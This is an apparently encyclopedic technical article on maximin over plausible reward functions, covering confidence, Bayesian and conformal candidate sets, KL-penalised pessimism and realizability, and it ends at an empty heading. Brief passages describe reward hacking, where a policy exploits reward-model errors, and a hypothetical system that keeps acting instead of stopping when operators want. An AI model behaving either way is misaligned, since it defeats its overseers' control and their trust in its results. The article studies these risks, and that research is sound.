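# Maximin over plausible reward functions when every candidate shares a blind spot

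## Plausible reward functions and the maximin rule

Maximin over plausible reward functions is a method for choosing how an artificial system should behave when nobody knows exactly what people want from it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer keeps every reward function that fits the evidence about human preferences, then looks for the behaviour whose worst score across them is highest. If the right reward function is among those kept, the system is guaranteed to do at least as well as that worst score. That condition is hard to meet when all the reward functions rest on the same mistaken assumption about what people value.

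### Rewards, policies and feedback

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A policy determines what the system does in each situation. The expected total reward $J(\pi, r)$ is the total the system would collect on average by following policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes $r$ as given and searches for the policy with the highest $J$.

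For many tasks, nobody can write down $r$. A household robot should work quickly and avoid breaking a vase, for example, but nobody can say exactly how many seconds of delay would be as bad as a broken vase. Researchers therefore infer the reward from feedback. This can be a comparison, where a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind most chatbots, relies on comparisons. Feedback can also be a demonstration, where a person carries out the task, or a correction, where a person steps in once the system's behaviour falls too far short and substitutes something better.

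Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat every piece of such feedback as confining the true reward function to some set. If a person judges one trajectory (the full sequence of situations and actions in a run) to be no better than another, that rules out every reward function under which the first scores higher. If an expert acted optimally, that rules out every reward function under which some other policy would beat the expert. A weaker reading lets the expert fall short of the best by up to a fixed amount, and so rules out less. A correction can be treated as a comparison between the system's own policy and the corrected one. The candidate set is the intersection of these sets, so it contains only the reward functions consistent with every piece of feedback. Lazzati and Metelli call it the feasible set, and in robust optimisation,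 the mathematics of decisions under worst-case assumptions, it is usually called the ambiguity set or uncertainty set.

Even unlimited feedback does not, in general, shrink the set of plausible reward functions to a single member, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two reward functions can lead to the same expert behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The simplest case is doubling every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which attaches an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the additions cancel,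 except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so no policy gains on any other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from observed behaviour.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If all the surviving reward functions share the same best policies, a designer can use any of them. According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless exactly when any two reward functions that would have produced the same data also give the same answer in the application at hand. Comparisons between trajectories can meet this condition in an ideal setting. In the standard Boltzmann model of human choice, a person prefers the first of two trajectories with probability $\sigma(\beta(G_1 - G_2))$, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the trajectories' total rewards, $\beta$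 measures how reliably the person picks the better one, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a complete record of these probabilities, from a person who sees everything that happens, fixes every $G$ up to one additive constant. That is enough to determine the best policy.

Actual feedback is less informative than this. People judge a limited number of pairs, and often they judge short clips of behaviour. Suppose a robot's task ends when it reaches a door. With a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to head straight for the door. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to wander for as long as possible. But the addition raises two clips of equal length by the same amount, so a person would choose the same clip under either reward. *Models of human preference for learning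 reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks of variable length, such comparisons cannot separate reward functions that differ by a constant, although their best policies can differ. Demonstrations put no constraint on the reward for anything that never came up while the expert was working.

### The rule and its guarantee

Most reward-learning methods deal with the leftover ambiguity by passing over it. As Lazzati and Metelli describe the usual practice, an algorithm arrives at an arbitrary member of the set, and the designer then optimises that member as if it were the truth, with no estimate of how much this could cost. The maximin rule uses the whole set. For each policy, find the lowest score that any candidate gives it, which is the policy's worst-case value. Then choose the policy whose worst-case value is highest. With $C$ for the candidate set:

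$$\pi_{\text{maximin}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{r \in C} \; J(\pi, r)$$

The proof of the guarantee takes one line. Let $r^*$ be the true reward function. If $r^* \in C$, then for every policy

$$J(\pi, r^*) \;\geq\; \min_{r \in C} J(\pi, r),$$

because the smallest number in a collection is never larger than any other number in it. The inequality holds for good and bad policies alike. Maximin contributes the choice of the policy for which the right-hand side is as large as possible.

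The argument needs no probabilities, and the designer never has to find out which candidate is the true one. But it does require $r^*$ to be in $C$. If $r^*$ is outside $C$, the inequality no longer constrains $J(\pi, r^*)$, yet the worst-case value that the designer computes stays the same.

Even if the candidate set contains $r^*$, the floor may be too low to be useful. Lazzati and Metelli measure this problem with a quantity they call uninformativeness, the worst-case loss that remains after the best robust choice. When it is too large, they suggest either collecting more feedback or accepting a guarantee weaker than a worst-case one. Enlarging the candidate set makes it more likely to contain $r^*$ but may lower the floor and cannot raise it, so someone has to decide how large to make the set.

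### Averaging and regret

Two other rules also use the whole set, and people easily confuse them with maximin. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions and the system must choose between options A and B.

| Option | Score under candidate 1 | Score under candidate 2 | Worst score | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |

Maximin selects B because its worst score is 3, while A's is 2. Averaging with equal weights selects A. Averaging requires a probability for each candidate reward function, but the exact figure hardly matters here because B has the higher average only if candidate 1 has a probability below one in seven.

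Minimax regret also selects A. The regret of an option under a candidate is the gap between its score and the best score available under that candidate. Under candidate 1 the best available is 10, so A has no regret and B has a regret of 6. Under candidate 2 the best is 3, so A has a regret of 1 and B has none. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. (If the system may randomise, minimax regret gives A a probability of 6/7 and brings the largest regret down to 6/7. Maximin still puts everything on B.)

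A designer who chooses B gives up 6 points under candidate 1 to gain 1 point under candidate 2. That is a poor trade if the points are ordinary gains, but a sensible one if a score of 2 represents irreversible harm. The case for maximin therefore depends on how harmful the low scores are, as well as on the absence of trustworthy probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli measure loss in planning tasks as the shortfall from the best achievable score, which makes their robust method a form of minimax regret. The one-line proof still works, again if the true reward is in the set, but it gives an upper bound on the shortfall, whereas maximin gives a lower bound on the score. Even a low bound on the shortfall allows a terrible outcome if every available policy was terrible.

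### A common zero point

Maximin compares scores across candidates to find the lowest one for each option, but feedback often does not determine those scores. Comparisons under the Boltzmann model determine total rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every score under candidate 2 in the table does not change candidate 2's preferences, but option A now scores 10 and 7, option B scores 4 and 8, and maximin switches from B to A. The shift leaves regret unchanged and raises both averages by 2.5, so the other two rules keep their choices. Multiplying candidate 2's original scores by ten changes the choice under all three rules.

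In "Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI" (LessWrong, 2 April 2015), Jessica Taylor proposed a way to set the zero point of each reward function. The aim was a system that changes the world little and does no harm by any plausible set of values. Taylor wrote of utility functions, which here are reward functions over final outcomes, and required each one in the set to give a score of zero to the status quo, meaning the outcome the system predicts if it shuts down.

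Under the normalisation, shutting down scores zero for every candidate, and it is always available, so the maximin policy's worst-case value cannot be negative. If the true utility function is in the set, the system will therefore, in expectation, leave people no worse off than if it had shut down at once. Sometimes this leaves it nothing to do but shut down, for instance when the set contains both a utility function and its negative. Fixing the zero also reduces the scale problem, because multiplying a candidate by a positive number cannot turn a gain into a loss. However, the choice among policies that score above zero under every candidate still depends on units, and if one utility function is much harder to raise than the rest, the system will put most of its effort into that one.

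Taylor also wanted the system to calculate its expectations from observations that locate it in the actual world. Without them, it could favour one utility function at another's expense in this world and do the reverse in another possible world, raising the expected value of both while leaving people in this world worse off. The observations should include whatever people already know, since otherwise the system could consider an action safe that better-informed people would consider harmful. Taylor doubted that anyone could write all of that down. Even the zero point set by the status quo is hard to calculate, because the status quo includes, for example, the chance that people will build a beneficial AI by themselves.

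A toy example in the same proposal shows that a maximin system can learn. One outcome is worth 5 under the first of two utility functions and 0 under the second, another is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. With no further information, maximin chooses the compromise, which guarantees 3. Suppose the system can first observe a signal that points to the correct utility function three times out of four. Following the signal scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 in expectation whichever function is correct, and no policy can guarantee a higher expected score. The calculation uses the probability of each signal under each utility function, but it doesn't require a probability that either function is correct.

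This gain conflicts with the requirement about observations. The more the system's starting information accounts for the evidence about human values, the less any later observation can change what it does, and Taylor saw no clear way to restore the learning without weakening the guarantee. A variant added a small weight on some ordinary goal, so that the system would pursue the goal cautiously and respond to a shutdown signal. But if the system learned that the goal was wrong, it might start repairing whichever utility functions it had so far reduced, instead of stopping as its operators wanted.

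### Maximin from demonstrations

Taylor's post contained no experiment. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) supplied an algorithm and some small tests, and is one origin of the rule as reward-learning researchers now use it. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, with unknown weights, and that an expert's policy is within ε of the best possible. The candidates are all the weights consistent with these assumptions. They treat the problem as a game between the agent, which chooses a policy, and an adversary, which chooses the candidate weights that are worst for that policy. They show that the game can be solved exactly in a reasonable number of steps, and they give a faster approximate method whose error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

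One of their examples shows how maximin differs from imitating the expert. An expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With ε set to 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, because 70 is within 25 of 90. Apprenticeship learning, an older approach that requires the system to do at least as well as the expert under every basic reward, selects the expert's route. Maximin selects the second route, which guarantees 90.

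In the main test, the expert crossed a 10×10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a 50×50 grid that contained a fifth type. Its maximin policy favoured the same terrain as the expert and avoided the fifth type completely, whereas a baseline that gave the new terrain a random reward did not. The expert had never faced a choice about the fifth terrain, so that terrain's weight could lie anywhere in the permitted range, and the worst candidate gave it the lowest value. The agent could be cautious in this way only because the designers had given the fifth terrain its own feature.

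A second test used a cart that balances a pole on a track, with a blue block on the left and a yellow block on the right. The agent did not know what either block did. With demonstrations from one expert, who had encountered only the blue block and kept away from it, the maximin policy stayed in a narrow range that avoided both. Huang and colleagues then added a second expert, who had encountered the yellow block and moved towards it. This ruled out the candidates in which the yellow block did serious harm, and the cart's range widened to the right.

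## How the size of the candidate set is chosen

Huang and colleagues had to choose ε, the expert's permitted shortfall, before their algorithm could select rewards. In their example of two routes, any value below 20 would have eliminated one of the two rewards, and maximin over the other would have chosen the expert's route. They could not determine the right value of ε from the demonstrations.

### What a radius measures

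The radius ε is the farthest a reward function can be from the best estimate and still be a candidate. Distance can mean the gap between two lists of feature weights, the share of probability left outside the set, or how much someone's beliefs would have to change. A designer who sets ε to zero trusts the best estimate completely. If ε is unlimited, the designer guards against every reward function in the class, and usually no policy can then guarantee a useful minimum reward.

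Some designers pick the set's radius by hand, or require each candidate to correlate to a chosen degree with a learned proxy reward. Statistical methods base the radius on something easier to interpret, such as a 5% chance that the set excludes the true reward function.

### A confidence set around the fitted reward

Preference learning usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model of choice with β set to 1. A person who compares outputs A and B prefers A with probability

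$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If $p$ is the probability that a person chooses A over B, then $r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of choosing A. If people make $n$ comparisons between A and B and 60% favour A, the best estimate of the reward difference is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is $1/\sqrt{n \times 0.6 \times 0.4}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

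| Comparisons | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Share of choices for A that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.405 | 0.005 to 0.805 | 50.1% to 69.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.405 | 0.365 to 0.445 | 59.0% to 61.0% |

The interval is the candidate set for this one difference. If new raters repeated the comparisons many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons makes the interval ten times narrower and raises the worst case for A's advantage over B from 0.005 to 0.365.

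With 90 comparisons the interval would start at −0.016. A maximin rule that scores everything relative to B would then choose B, which most raters rejected, because B scores exactly zero and A might score slightly less. If the rule scored everything relative to A, it would choose A. This zero-point problem matters most when data are scarce and the intervals are wide.

A useful reward function has to score outputs that nobody has compared. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, assume, as Huang and colleagues did, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, here $d$ of them: $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,a)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $a$. They take the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable and build a confidence set around them:

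$$C = \{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{V} \le \rho_N\}, \qquad \rho_N = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(3/\delta)}{\gamma_B^2\, N} + \nu B^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ sets the tolerated chance of failure, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The matrix $V$ records how the two responses in each comparison differed in their features, and the small term $\nu$ ensures that $V$ has an inverse. The distance $\|\cdot\|_V$ gives more weight to feature directions that the comparisons covered, so the set is narrow in those directions and long in the others. Latham and Moharrami collect choices from two groups of people, and with probability at least $1 - 2\delta/3$ both groups' true weights lie in their respective sets.

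The constant $B$ is the largest size that the designer allows the weights to have. It affects the radius of the candidate set through $\gamma_B = 1/(2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B})$. A larger $B$ allows for cases where one response is far better than the other. People nearly always choose the better response in those cases, so each further choice gives almost no information about how much better it is. Raising $B$ from 1 to 3 makes the radius about 43 times larger if $\nu$ is negligible, and returning it to its original size would take about 1,800 times as many comparisons. The designer has to assume a value for $B$ because no amount of data can determine it.

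### From the set to a cautious choice

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use such a set to choose among a language model's answers. Their model of choice multiplies the reward difference by the rater's reliability, which they estimate from what they know about the rater. A rater with negative reliability tends to choose the worse answer. Because they estimate both rewards and reliabilities from the same data, their intervals are wider than those of a method that assumes all raters are equally reliable.

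With linear rewards, the worst score that any candidate gives an answer has a closed form. Let $\Sigma$ be the estimated covariance of the weights, scaled so that their sampling variance is $\Sigma/n$. The set contains every $\theta = \hat\theta + v$ with $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v \le q^2/n$, where $q$ is the number of standard errors the designer allows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $v \cdot \phi$ cannot be lower than $-q\sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma \phi / n}$, and it reaches that value when $v$ points along $-\Sigma\phi$. Hence

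$$\min_{\theta \in C} r_\theta(x,a) = r_{\hat\theta}(x,a) - q\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}{n}},$$

which is the lower end of an ordinary confidence interval.

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The pessimistic version picks the answer with the highest lower bound, which is the estimated reward minus $q$ standard errors. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.8, and another has 1.5 with a standard error of 0.2. With $q$ = 1.96, the lower bounds are 0.43 and 1.11, so the pessimistic version picks the second answer.

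The argument for this rule is short, and Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give it for a choice among a few options. Let $L(a)$ be a valid lower bound on $r(a)$, let $a^*$ be the best option and let $\hat a$ be the one with the highest lower bound. Then

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - L(a^*).$$

The first step holds because $L(\hat a)$ is at most $r(\hat a)$, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest bound. The designer loses at most the amount by which the bound underestimates the best option. Someone who trusts the point estimates can lose much more, because a poor option with little data may look excellent by chance. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the average loss of pessimistic best-of-N shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, with a constant that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best answers.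 They measure the loss against the best of the N answers, so the bound on the loss can be small even if all N are bad.

An interval of 1.96 standard errors covers the reward of one given answer about 95% of the time. A set that contains all the true weights at once with the same probability has to be larger, with a radius of about 2.8 standard errors for three features and about 33 for a thousand. A designer who uses the familiar 1.96 with three features gets a set that contains the true weights only about 72% of the time. Liu, Lu and Sun account for the larger radius in their theorem by letting $q$ depend on the number of parameters and on the tolerated chance of failure.

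Liu, Lu and Sun also tested the intervals in simulation. With 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time, averaged over 2,000 trials. The formula, which is exact only for unlimited data, is therefore accurate at these sample sizes. But they generated the simulated choices from the same model they fitted, so the test does not show whether the model describes people.

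The lower bound for each answer is also more pessimistic than the maximin rule requires, because the worst candidate can differ from answer to answer, whereas a maximin policy is evaluated against one candidate across all prompts. Latham and Moharrami avoid some of this pessimism by averaging a policy's features over all prompts before bounding the error of that average, $\rho_N \|\mathbb{E}_\pi \phi\|_{V^{-1}}$, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. They use the bound to certify that a policy gives a protected group at least a minimum expected reward. That minimum also needs a fixed zero point, but they point out that stating the requirement relative to the reference policy's reward avoids the problem.

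Jiang and Xie describe a more general method that does not require rewards to be linear. The designer chooses a class of functions and keeps every function whose misfit to the data is below a threshold. They work with value functions, which predict the total reward that follows an action. The threshold must be high enough that chance errors do not exclude the true function. It rises with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class and falls as data accumulate. A larger class therefore needs a higher threshold even if the smaller one already contained the true function.

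### A share of posterior belief

A Bayesian designer starts with a prior, which gives each candidate a probability before any feedback. The designer multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. The designer then adds candidates to the set, most probable first, until their total posterior probability reaches a chosen share, such as 95%. If the list of candidates is finite, no smaller set reaches that share.

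In the earlier example, 60 of 100 comparisons favour A. Suppose the designer starts with four equally likely hypotheses about how often people prefer A.

| Share preferring A | Reward difference | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10.8% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 80.8% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 8.4% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.002% |

An 80% set contains only the 60% hypothesis. A 90% set adds the 50% hypothesis, which reduces A's worst-case advantage to zero. A 95% set also includes the 70% hypothesis.

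Given the prior and the data, the true reward function has at most a 5% probability of lying outside a 95% credible set. A 95% confidence level instead describes how often, over many datasets, a procedure produces a set that contains the true reward function. Credible and confidence sets nearly coincide with a flat prior and plenty of data, but with little data, designers with different priors will keep different candidates.

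Choosing the set by posterior probability also ignores how much harm an action could do. Suppose a candidate with a 4% posterior probability assigns some action a catastrophically low reward. A 95% set can leave that candidate out, and the maximin policy may then take the action. The designer could use a 99.9% set instead, but it would include many improbable candidates that make harmless actions look bad. Some designs reduce this problem by having a human mentor take over when the worst case looks poor.

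Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a neural reward model, so researchers either train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat their scores as posterior samples, or place a Bayesian layer on top of a single network.

### A price on the adversary's moves

A set has a hard edge, and a candidate just outside it counts for nothing. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the edge with a price. They start from a distribution $p$ over the reward of a single answer, for example equal weight on the scores of ten reward models. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ in order to lower the expected reward, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log(Q/p)]$. This divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $p$ and infinite when $Q$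 puts weight on a value that $p$ rules out. (The letter $\beta$ now stands for a price and has nothing to do with the reliability of raters.) The effective reward of the answer is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) \right\}.$$

Consider the distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$ with $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which is $p$ with extra weight on low rewards. Then $\log(Q/p) = \log(Q/Q^*) - r/\beta - \log Z$. Averaging both sides over $Q$, multiplying by $\beta$ and moving the reward to the left gives

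$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*) - \beta \log Z.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$. It is never negative, and it vanishes when $Q = Q^*$. So the adversary chooses $Q^*$, and

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

The price decides how far this number falls below the average. When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta$, its average is close to $1 - \mu/\beta$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward, and $\tilde r$ approaches $\mu$. At the other extreme, take $K$ reward models with equal weight. The average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is at most its largest term and at least that term divided by $K$, so

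$$\min_i r_i \;\le\; \tilde r \;\le\; \min_i r_i + \beta \log K.$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest score in the group. Averaging a group of reward models and taking their minimum, both already used as rules of thumb, are therefore the two ends of one scale.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten models, of which eight give a suspect answer a high reward and two give it a low one. If the eight score it at 2 and the two at −2, the mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2.

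| Price $\beta$ | Weight the adversary puts on the two low scores | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −1.84 | −13.02 |

The last column shows a third rule of thumb, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. Here the scores form two clusters, and when $\beta$ is small the rule gives the answer a reward far below the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small groups of models, because the exact formula is very sensitive to single low scores when $\beta$ is small, and a few models give little information about the distribution's shape beyond its variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

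The effective reward guarantees that the expected reward under any belief $Q$ is at least $\tilde r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. In the example, the effective reward at $\beta = 1$ is −0.46, but the answer is worth −2 if one of the two low-scoring models is right. A designer who wants a fixed lower bound can limit the divergence instead of penalizing it, and take the lowest expected reward over every $Q$ within that limit. The limit is a radius in the ordinary sense. At zero, $Q$ must equal $p$. At $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten models, $Q$ can put all its weight on any one model, so the bound is the minimum reward across the models.

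Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback already has a penalty of the same kind. It penalizes the policy by $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for both penalties, though they note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and could differ. With a shared $\beta$, a designer who lowers it to let the policy move further from the reference also makes the adversary stronger.

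Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian reading of the same training objective gives $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain answers instead of lowering it. In the example at $\beta = 1$, this gives 1.78, well above the mean. They prefer the pessimistic formula because they want to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and those errors are likely to be in answers on which the models disagree.

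The result depends heavily on $p$. If the spread of the scores does not track their likely error, the adversary attacks the wrong answers. Hahami and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the usual training loss, which treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same verdict and so discards information about confidence. They suggest training on graded preferences with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

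### Calibration on held-out feedback

Another approach is to use held-out data to measure how wide the set must be. In conformal prediction, a statistician fits a model, records its errors on held-out examples, and sets a margin large enough to have covered, say, 90% of them. If a new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones (roughly, it could just as well have been one of them), it falls within the margin with probability at least 90%, however poor the model is. This is difficult to apply to rewards because nobody observes the true reward, so a reward model's errors cannot be recorded.

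In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrate against recorded reward scores instead. Their reward model predicts a range for each response, and they widen or narrow the ranges until enough held-out scores fall inside. During training, they give less weight to responses with wide ranges. The coverage theorem requires the policy's responses to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, but the paper's motivation for the method is that a policy in training drifts towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The theorem does not apply to those responses, where the guarantee matters most. The ranges also cover the recorded score, including any error shared by the people or models who gave it.

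*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that uses a significance test to set its cut-off. The method measures how far a response lies, in the reward model's internal representation, from the language model's responses before reinforcement learning. If a response that distant would be rarer than, say, 1 in 100, the method flags it as a likely case of reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. The cut-off sets a radius around familiar responses but does not give the probability that a reward function is the true one.

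*Beyond Prediction* (2026) gives a way around the missing observations. It first builds a conformal set for something observable, then finds the hidden quantities that would make an outcome in that set likely enough. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preferences. It fits a first policy on some of the comparisons and uses others to measure how surprising people's actual choices are under that policy. For a new pair of answers, the prediction set then contains "A", "B", both or neither, and it includes the person's actual choice with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The set of reward differences uses a second, larger error level $\alpha$. It contains every reward difference under which a choice falls in the prediction set with probability at least $1 - \gamma/\alpha$. If the choice model is correct, this set contains the true difference with probability at least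 $1 - \alpha$.

If $\alpha$ = 10%, $\gamma$ = 2% and the prediction set is "A" alone, the designer keeps every reward difference of at least log 4 = 1.39 in A's favour, meaning people choose A at least 80% of the time. If the prediction set contains both answers, the designer keeps every possible difference. A pair that splits people 60 to 40 normally gives the second result, because a set with only one answer could not be right 98% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the confidence interval for that pair is very narrow, but the conformal set still includes every difference because it depends on how well one can predict a single choice. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove a related limit for their trained policy. In a worst-case example, its shortfall contains a term proportional to $\gamma + 1/n_{\mathrm{cal}}$, where $n_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the number of calibration comparisons, and this term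 does not shrink as they add unlabelled examples to the final stage of training.

Their policy also maximises the worst-case expected log-likelihood of people's choices over the set, rather than a floor on reward. This pulls its implied preferences towards even odds wherever the evidence is weak. The gains so far are small. In tests with the language model Qwen3-8B, the trained policy predicted which of two answers was preferred 66.6% of the time, against 66.5% for ordinary training on the same kind of data, and its prediction sets for full rankings were about 3% smaller on average.

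When the choice model is wrong, the chance that the candidate set misses the true reward difference is at most $\alpha(1 + \Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the true probabilities of people's choices and those the model derives from the true rewards. With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\gamma$ = 2%, a mismatch of 2 percentage points raises the bound from 10% to 20%, and a mismatch of 18 points raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Comparisons between two answers cannot reveal $\Delta$ by themselves, because any split other than a unanimous one corresponds exactly to some reward difference. If people choose one answer for a reason unrelated to its true value, the Bradley–Terry model still fits their choices perfectly, but with the wrong rewards.

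### Realizability

These methods all measure the error from limited data within a class of reward functions that the designer fixed beforehand. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true reward function. For the confidence set, this means that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. For the posterior set, the prior must give the true reward some probability. The adversary's distribution $p$ must do the same, because the penalty for moving to a value that has no probability under $p$ is infinite.

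Latham and Moharrami explain what this requires when the features come from a neural network. A designer can always fit a final layer of weights on top of a frozen network, but a successful fit does not show that any choice of weights gives the true reward. If none does, the radius must include an extra term for the gap between the true reward and the nearest function in the class. They note that this term may not vanish with more preference data.

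In the example with four hypotheses about A and B, the designer gets little warning if the true hypothesis, 60%, is left out and only 50%, 70% and 80% remain. After 100 comparisons, 60% of them for A, the posterior probability is about 56% on the 50% hypothesis and 44% on the 70% hypothesis. After 10,000 comparisons with the same proportion for A, the 50% hypothesis has all but about one part in 40 billion of the posterior probability. A 95% set and a 99.9% set then both contain only that hypothesis, and the designer concludes that B is as good as A, when the true difference is 0.405 in A's favour.

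## What it means for every candidate to share a mistake

In the last example, the designer became almost certain of a wrong answer because the right one was missing from the list. Usually the omission is less obvious, because the designer makes a wrong assumption about what people value or how they choose, and every candidate shares it.

### A definition

Take two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and consider how much better $\pi$ is. A candidate set $C$ has a shared blind spot if, for some such pair and some margin $m > 0$, every candidate $r$ in $C$ satisfies

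$$J(\pi, r) - J(\pi', r) \;\ge\; J(\pi, r^*) - J(\pi', r^*) + m,$$

and if this stays true however much more feedback of the same kind the designer collects. Every candidate then overrates $\pi$ relative to $\pi'$ by at least $m$, though some may overrate it by more than others. Suppose $\pi'$ is a fallback, such as shutting down, that scores zero under every candidate and under $r^*$. The worst-case value of $\pi$ is then at least $m$ higher than what $\pi$ is really worth, so the guarantee is false by at least that amount.

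A set with a shared blind spot cannot contain $r^*$, because substituting $r^*$ for $r$ gives $0 \ge m$. But a set can exclude $r^*$ without having a shared blind spot. Suppose options A and B are equally good and the set has two candidates, one that scores A 1 point above B and one that scores B 3 points above A. They err in opposite directions, so the lowest estimate of A's advantage, −3, is below the true value of 0.

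Suppose the choice is among a fixed list of answers, and a closed and bounded set of candidates contains every weighted average of its members, as the confidence sets around a fitted reward do. If the set contains neither $r^*$ nor any copy of $r^*$ with a constant added to all its scores, the candidates must share a mistake. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are two policies whose difference in expected reward every candidate gets wrong in the same direction.

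A small sample can produce the same inequality by chance. More comparisons correct this kind of error, but they don't correct a shared blind spot, because the new comparisons contain the same mistake.

More feedback does not resolve ambiguity either. Feedback on clips of equal length will never distinguish whether a robot that should reach a door gets −1 or +1 for each step. But both rewards stay in the candidate set, so a maximin policy guards against both, though the return it guarantees is low. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contrasts such ambiguity with misspecification, which arises when the designer assumes the wrong relationship between rewards and behaviour.

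Disagreement among candidates is easier to notice than a shared mistake. If two candidates rank two answers differently, at least one candidate is wrong, but the other may be right. Candidates can disagree about many things, such as how much humour is worth, and still all overrate long answers.

### Values without a term

Huang and colleagues gave the unknown fifth terrain in their grid its own feature. If they had recorded it as one of the four familiar types instead, every candidate reward function would have given it that type's score, whatever the weights.

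A missing term can also distort the weights on the others. Suppose a household robot's reward has terms for time and broken objects but none for noise, and the person who demonstrates the task moves slowly at night to avoid waking a child. The robot can explain the slow demonstrations only by inferring that delay matters little or that breakages matter a great deal. Every candidate will then omit noise and have the wrong weights on time and breakages, and more nights of demonstrations will make the robot more confident in those weights.

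### Wrong models of how people choose

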